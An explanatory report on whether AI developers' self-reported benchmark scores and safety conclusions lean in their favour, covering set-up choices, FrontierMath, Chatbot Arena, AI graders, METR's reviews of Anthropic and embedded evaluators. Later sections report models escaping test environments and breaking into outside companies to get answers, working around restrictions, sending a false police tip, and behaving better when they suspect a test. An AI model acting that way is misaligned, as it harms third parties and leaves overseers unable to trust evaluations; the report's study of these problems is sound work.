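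The two direct comparisons moderately support the prediction that developers' figures tend to be too high. Neither comparison found invented scores, but they were not designed to look for them.

### Differences in set-up

Legitimate differences in set-up can also produce a gap. For longer tasks, the most important choice is usually the scaffold or harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, different prompts and settings moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, a range that chance could explain.

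*Rollout Cards* (2026) lists older cases in which one model got very different scores on the same benchmark. LLaMA-65B's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 14.9 points, and GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 15.6 points. In another case, rewording the prompt template moved the score by 24.6 points. Differences this large could easily produce Donahue's five-point average without any bias in the marking.

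A developer chooses the set-up for its own test, and may choose the one that gives the best score. In September 2026 OpenAI published a score of 99.99% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the foundation that created the benchmark also measured 99.9%, using a particularly powerful harness. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%. Both results are genuine. The higher one is more relevant to a customer who will build good tools around the model, and the lower one is more useful for comparing Astra with other models tested the same way.

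*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor test a model under both the company's set-up and a standard one, and publish both scores. This would also make it easier to compare companies' models. *The novelty exposed* examined 40 reports and found that developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports in 22 of them, and had rerun the competing models under one set-up in only eight. A developer's score from a carefully tuned set-up can therefore appear beside a rival's score from a standard one.

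Outsiders can also test a model badly. Many of them reach open-weight models through companies that host copies, and some of those copies work poorly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared 103 such services with copies it ran itself and found that 24 scored significantly lower (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026). When Epoch tested hosting companies, some cut answers short or returned error messages, and Epoch counted the errors as wrong answers for that experiment. An outsider who used a faulty service without noticing could accuse an honest developer of inflating its score.

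Even the method of connecting to a model can affect its score. Epoch cites a report by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 points higher on one benchmark through the company's own interface than through a common standard one. MiniMax has an interest in that result, but OpenAI also reported higher scores through its own interface, by up to 3%.

Evaluators often cannot find out afterwards which differences in set-up caused a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of three points. Epoch thought the settings were responsible but could not identify which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and other details. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both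 a developer and an outsider had reported scores. Developers had disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat those tests, and outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of them.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that usually take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve over 25% of them, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch, which created the benchmark, measured its score at 10%.

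BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, saying at the launch that the company got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". With these settings, the model used much more computing power on each problem. *Nobody's Perfect* reports Epoch's suggestion that the difference might be due to OpenAI using more computing power, a better scaffold, or a different set of problems. OpenAI could have run the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch ran 290 from a later one.

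The difference in problem sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the 290 included all the original 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would have solved only 29 of the original 180, or 16%, while OpenAI's figure implies at least 45.

On a second benchmark, a drop in scores appears to reflect a change in the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that a preview of o3, tested in December on an earlier set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. In April, the public version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models and that customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not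 trained the public version directly on it. ARC Prize, an outside organization, tested both versions, so lenient marking by OpenAI cannot explain the drop.

On its high setting, the public version of o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its ranking because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier.

As far as anyone has shown, the score in OpenAI's announcement was not false. But it was about two and a half times as high as the score of the product released later, and readers could easily mistake one for the other. This fits the prediction that developers' results will more often lean in their favour than be fabricated.

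The episode also raised doubts about the benchmark's independence, because OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing when it published the statement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. According to a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the company's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

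A company that holds the answers could use them to raise its score, and a verbal promise not to is weak protection. Yet Epoch later published a result that embarrassed its funder. Epoch's contract left it free to evaluate any model on the problems and publish the scores, and that freedom may have mattered more than who paid. The case shows that a paid evaluator can still be strict, though one case is little evidence about evaluators in general.

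Epoch AI released a new version of its FrontierMath test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All models scored higher on the new version and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore good enough for ranking models but understated what each could do. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of the new version.

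### The best of several attempts

A company can also raise its score by testing repeatedly and publishing the best result. Suppose that a model's true score is 70%, and that luck moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of two points. Five typical runs would give 67.7, 69.0, 70.0, 71.0 and 72.3. Every answer has been marked correctly and the average is exactly 70, but a company that reports only the best run gains 2.3 points. The expected gain is:

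average best score = true score + k × standard deviation of one run

The multiplier k depends on the number of runs, assuming that luck follows a bell curve:

| Number of runs | k | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.5 |

The gain from reporting the best of several runs grows slowly after the first few, and it is smaller on benchmarks with more questions, because luck matters less. Reporting the average of all the runs removes the gain. New York's re-scoring of near misses raised scores in a similar way.

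*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused large developers of doing this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Members of the public type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so the marking is blind. A statistical model converts the votes into scores.

The Arena also let developers test unreleased models under false names and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could see how each variant scored and release the one that scored highest. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose own models were ranked, so they had a stake in the dispute too.

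To see how much scores depended on luck, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

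LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would vary. LMArena, which runs the ranking, calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error on Cohere's two identical entries overlapped, and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for.

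Cohere's own test allows a rough check. Its margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If a developer entered 27 identical models with that much random error in each score, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average. That is well below the simulated gains and about twice LMArena's figure, mainly because LMArena assumed more votes. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 21-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of the time instead of 50%. The distortion is small, but the models are so close together that it could still move one up several places.

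*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the ranking, makes a further objection that seems right. If the variants really differ in quality, picking the best one is product development, and the higher score is deserved. This defence works only if the developer then releases the winning variant. Of the cases here, Meta's Llama 4 listing comes closest to fabrication. The listed model was a customised version that Meta had optimised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

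Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants in private. If a model was tested before its release, its score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. These new votes serve the same purpose as Chicago's retests. If a developer offers early access on Arena and then releases a different model, Arena removes the released model until it can be retested.

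Evidence from the Arena supports part of the prediction that barring selective re-runs helps more than hiding names, because developers still chose which result to keep when names were hidden. But nobody has compared the ranking with and without private testing, so the benefit of a ban is a statistical estimate rather than a measured effect like New York's.

Developers have even more freedom with scores they measure themselves. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI said the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of its reasoning settings. Forlini compared successive versions of the page and found several figures had changed within hours. Astra's listed rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed maths score for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's competing model, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

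Those changes made Astra look better for a while, but others did not. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark. It also more than doubled an older OpenAI model's score on a cybersecurity test, then considered returning to the original figure. The company told Forlini it was making corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, told her that the technical report on Astra did not even give the number of questions in the test for false statements.

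### AI models that grade other models

The prediction that bias grows where marking needs judgement is harder to test. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so marking it needs no judgement, and Donahue's average combines 15 benchmarks, so it doesn't show differences between them. FrontierMath had a large gap even though software checks the answers, because the judgement lay in choosing the model and set-up. Research on AI graders gives more direct evidence about marking.

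An AI grader that is a version of the model under test, or comes from the same company, may favour answers like its own, which researchers call self-preference. The simplest way to measure this is to compare the marks a model gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. But a strong model's higher marks for its own answers may reflect quality rather than bias, because its answers are better.

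*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. It takes only questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or clearly worse, and measures how often the grader still prefers that answer. It then replaces the answer with an equally poor one from a model of similar ability:

self-preference = chance of favouring its own poor answer − chance of favouring another model's equally poor answer

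If a grader prefers its own wrong answer 30% of the time and a similar model's wrong answer 26% of the time, its self-preference is four percentage points. The other 26 points come from questions too hard for the grader to mark, and a study without the similar model for comparison would have counted them as bias too.

Some apparent self-preference has disappeared under better controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models rated their own and other models' choices on qualities such as coherence and originality. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own choices the most, but nearly all the other graders also rated them highly. No significant self-preference remained after the study adjusted for quality and excluded two graders that were poor at telling good work from bad. The graders still varied considerably, so an average near zero does not show that every grader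 is free of self-preference.

Other studies have found that graders prefer related models even after such adjustments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several, including one that allowed for the quality of the answers and found that graders favoured models from their own family. The question is therefore open, and the answer may depend on the task and the grader. A company that grades its new model with an older one from the same family should at least check the results with an unrelated grader.

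*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) reports the closest AI counterpart to blind marking, an experiment in which seven AI graders scored three models' answers to 58 questions, once without the models' names and once with them. Showing the names raised scores slightly on factual questions, moderately on difficult reasoning tasks and most on politically sensitive topics, where one grader gave 7.00 points more and another 1.56 points more. This pattern matches the prediction about judgement. But the benchmark is small, and with seven graders and four types of question, a few of the differences could easily be due to chance. If the names raised all three models' scores equally, the effect was leniency rather than favouritism.

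Author labels can mislead a grader. The study that found no significant self-preference also found that labelling work as the grader's own or as another model's shifted the scores in both directions. A program can easily delete the names, which removes this source of error.

Anonymizing answers cannot remove the author's style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigated writing style and training data as possible causes of self-preference, and research cited in *Who Judges Matters* links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the grader. A model's own phrasing is predictable to it even without a name attached, much as verb forms still revealed a pupil's sex on Israel's anonymous scripts. Using several graders from unrelated developers would reduce the effect of each one's preferences, though none of them would be blind.

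## AI safety evaluations: developers' conclusions and outside reviews

In a safety evaluation, an AI developer usually weighs test results, monitoring records and staff opinions, and concludes that a risk is "low" or "very low". This conclusion is rarely a score that someone else can measure again, so the closest equivalent to second marking is an outside review of the same evidence. METR has written several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, it agreed with the company's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

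### A second marking of one risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. One section deals with misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model working inside a company or government might tamper with the institution's systems or decisions, for instance by distorting safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists.

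Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not deliberately evade the company's checks without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic had seen its models misbehave in ways it did not consider catastrophic but had found no severe, hidden misalignment, and it took this as evidence that there was none.

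A clean record is more reassuring when the checks are better at finding problems. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If the checks would expose such a model 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) present METR's assessment of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after comments from the company and kept all its conclusions.

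Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Which explanation is right matters for the next model, because good safeguards might keep working on a somewhat more capable model, whereas a risk that is low because the model is weak can rise as soon as the company trains a stronger one. The company and METR reached the same conclusion, so comparing only their conclusions, as an exam board compares two markers' grades, would show no gap, even though METR had a much lower opinion of the company's reasoning.

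After seeing the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In terms of the illustration, they moved some way from the 90% case towards the 30% one, which readers of the public version could not do. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the examples out, since describing how a model got past a monitor could help others do it again. But the omission still made the company look better, even though nobody stated anything false. This fits the prediction that developers' results are more often biased in their favour than fabricated. As far as METR could judge, the rating itself was not biased.

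### Five reviews of one company

The October review was one of at least five that METR published on Anthropic's risk assessments in just over a year. In the first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Anthropic released together with the report and a review by two of its own staff.

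Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the company had mostly represented its evidence clearly. METR's main disagreement, which it explained in March (METR, 2026), was that the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, which would make the model's good results less informative.

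A review two months later was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that favoured the company's conclusion.

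METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Not a rejection of the main argument |
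| March 2026, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | The model may have recognised tests |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Agreed, partly on later evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The methods might miss a higher risk |
| November 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

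Five agreements out of five are little evidence about how often developers get such ratings right. Even if the five cases had been unrelated, the result would be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a true disagreement rate as high as 45%. The cases were closely related, because one organisation reviewed one company's overlapping arguments about similar models. There are also no known correct ratings to compare these with. No catastrophe has followed, but that would usually be true even if the risk had been several times higher than Anthropic thought.

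The sample is also skewed toward favorable reviews, because a company that expects an embarrassing review has less reason to ask for one. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that outside reviewers would agree with developers that publish less.

The reviews give some support to the prediction that good intentions do not prevent bias. Anthropic has accepted commercial costs for safety, such as strong filters against biological misuse, yet METR twice found its evidence inadequate. But evidence can be inadequate without being biased, and the science of AI evaluation may be too new for anyone to produce better evidence.

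Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, leans towards that explanation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should spend their time producing evidence instead of checking claims. If she is right, it is hard to test whether bias grows where marking needs judgement, because nearly everything in a risk report needs judgement and there is no equivalent of a multiple-choice paper for comparison.

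Cotra also wants reviewers to publish their evidence so that readers can judge the reviewers. In November, METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which evidence was missing. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most want to see evidence of that kind.

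### Rivals and governments as second markers

In a different kind of outside review, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results that August under nearly the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

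Anthropic and OpenAI each found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with misuse. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but were easier to talk out of their rules than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

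A proper test for favouritism would use the same method as Lavy's study of boys and girls in Israel:

combined favouritism = (Anthropic's score for its model − Anthropic's score for OpenAI's) − (OpenAI's score for Anthropic's model − OpenAI's score for its own)

If Anthropic's marking put its own model four points ahead and OpenAI's marking put that same model two points behind, the combined favouritism would be six points. This calculation works only if both companies use the same test, but they used different ones, and both warned that they knew their own models too well for an exact comparison. The exercise therefore makes gross unfairness between the two unlikely, but a modest bias is still quite possible. Companies may also be kinder to a rival that is about to publish a report on them.

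Government tests are hard to compare with developers' tests for the same reason. In December 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of their cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tested. In its system card, OpenAI reported that o1 had solved 46% of challenges at high-school level and 13% of those at professional level. Because the tasks differed, comparing these results cannot show whether OpenAI's marking was lenient.

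Tests of safeguards are more informative, because one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described what the same two governments had found in its products. The American institute discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Other protections at first made the flaws appear useless, but the testers combined them with an attack on the model and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within a day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

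These outside testers were stricter than OpenAI, or at least found flaws it had missed. However, they had been asked to look for flaws, so their findings could only make the assessment less favorable. Sweden's re-markers may have been stricter than usual for a similar reason. The results show that outside testing is useful, but not that OpenAI's own testers were biased, since a second team of OpenAI employees might have found some of the same flaws.

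### Thresholds that moved

The evidence on whether AI developers judge borderline results leniently, as New York's teachers did at the pass mark, comes from individual decisions. The best documented are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes so much about them.

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Its models meet the revised research threshold if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI helped. In August, Anthropic found that progress was speeding up but had not doubled in pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

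A doubling can't be measured precisely, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. If the best estimate were 1.8 times the old pace, with a margin of 0.4 either way, the true figure could be above or below two. This disputed result near a threshold was resolved in the developer's favour, as would be expected from the school evidence, but one such case could easily be an honest difference of opinion.

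The evidence also changed as the models improved. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of research ability had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. Every new model got nearly full marks, so the company had to rely more on surveys and general judgement, which are easier to interpret favourably. As a result, it has the most discretion when its models are closest to the threshold.

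Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that contains its thresholds. Version 3 dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a safety-minded company has more influence over the industry if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but any developer could use the same argument to relax any rule that threatened to hold it back.

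Other decisions went the opposite way, toward caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence. Both companies were acting as a precaution, which New York's teachers did not do by failing pupils.

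The two kinds of decision differ in their consequences for the company. Extra safeguards annoyed some users and used some computing power, but both products still went on sale. A commitment to stop could have made a company fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic dropped that commitment. This pattern would fit the prediction that the lean is concentrated at thresholds with serious consequences, but it rests on only a handful of decisions. Cotra also reports a recent exception, in which both companies slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety.

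### Incidents that the companies disclosed

A second marker can assess only the evidence she receives. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had detected this at the time.

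Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered the failures or required the companies to disclose them.

The argument is too strong for the first incident, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity and might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI or gone public by itself. The argument works better for Anthropic's three cases, which came to light only when the company reviewed its logs.

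In October Anthropic published a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

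In one case, from July, a Claude model sent false information to a police website in Philadelphia. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had held the evidence all along, but the message had been marked as spam, and they had no reason to connect it with an AI test. Only the developer had both the message and the log that explained it. Outsiders may therefore have traces of an incident and still be unable to recognise it.

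A company that discloses an incident also gets to interpret it first. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. A misconfigured test explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then broke into other companies' systems.

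In Chicago and New York, education authorities held every pupil's scores, so researchers could search them for signs of cheating without relying on teachers to confess. No outside body holds a comparable record of AI tests, so nobody can estimate how many incidents remain undisclosed. The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will report more failures than one that does not look. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse, which made its record look worse even though it suggested better reporting.

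Outsiders became more useful once they knew where to look. In August, METR published the methods it used to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

### Models that recognise a test

Replacing the developer with an outside evaluator cannot correct for an AI model that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. Models often notice signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or an opportunity to misbehave that is too convenient, and some mention this in their written reasoning. If they then behave better than they would in ordinary use, the developer and the outside evaluator will both get results that are too reassuring.

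The effect can be large:

observed misbehaviour = share of tests suspected × misbehaviour when suspicious + share not suspected × misbehaviour when unsuspecting

Suppose a model classifies 96% of its tests as probable tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of tests. If the model never classifies ordinary use as a probable test, its misbehaviour rate there will be 5%, 25 times the observed rate. A second evaluator whose tests were equally recognisable would underestimate the rate by the same amount.

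The 96% in the example comes from a real test, but the rest is invented. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The developer and the government agreed on an unwelcome result, which is slight evidence against the view that developers' findings always lean in their favour. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it, and it may also suspect tests during ordinary work, which would bring the two rates closer together.

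Experiments suggest that some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained o3 not to deceive people or hide what it was doing. Such behaviour fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it misbehaved more when the researchers removed signs of suspicion from its reasoning. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model behaving better when it suspected a test.

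An independent evaluator may at least be more willing to admit that a test has failed. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that its good behaviour was weak evidence. Anthropic published Apollo's decision in its own report on the model.

The more promising remedies require inside knowledge and access. Evaluators can build tests from records of real work, which are harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, or they can alter the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did. Outside evaluators who can only send the model messages can do neither, however independent they are of the developer.

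## Current arrangements for outside evaluation of AI developers

Until recently, most outside evaluators could only send messages to a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this an embedded assessment (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) and point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have on-site inspectors. By December both companies had agreements in place with quite different terms.

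### Tests before release

Under the older arrangement, a developer invites or hires an evaluator to test a model for a limited time before release. Developers' policies make this optional. Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays. Unpaid evaluators may face limits on what they can report, and paid ones may have a conflict of interest. Some developers have also reportedly demanded results on very short deadlines.

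Testing a finished model can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught them. Much of the danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it gains if companies accept this argument, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

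Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. All four companies had agreed to take part, so the exercise gives no information about companies that would have refused.

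### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of its internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October Anthropic announced an ongoing arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in the company's offices on its equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

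METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has given up the veto it held over the October review. Anthropic can still require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them, so the limits on this power depend partly on its own judgement. In its November review of automated research, METR was at least free to say whether its findings depended on redacted material.

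Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well. It seeks donations and reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The operational condition is harder to meet because AI companies supply METR with access to their models and with tokens, the units in which they measure use. METR could survive without Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's internal systems.

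Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is closer to that of the Gujarat factories, which hired their own auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a wider interest in the industry's success. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

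### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, each with a separate task.

Among OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators, Apollo Research's is the largest. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing or internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report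 mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside evaluation. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire might receive another such offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, although declining this one suggests some independence.

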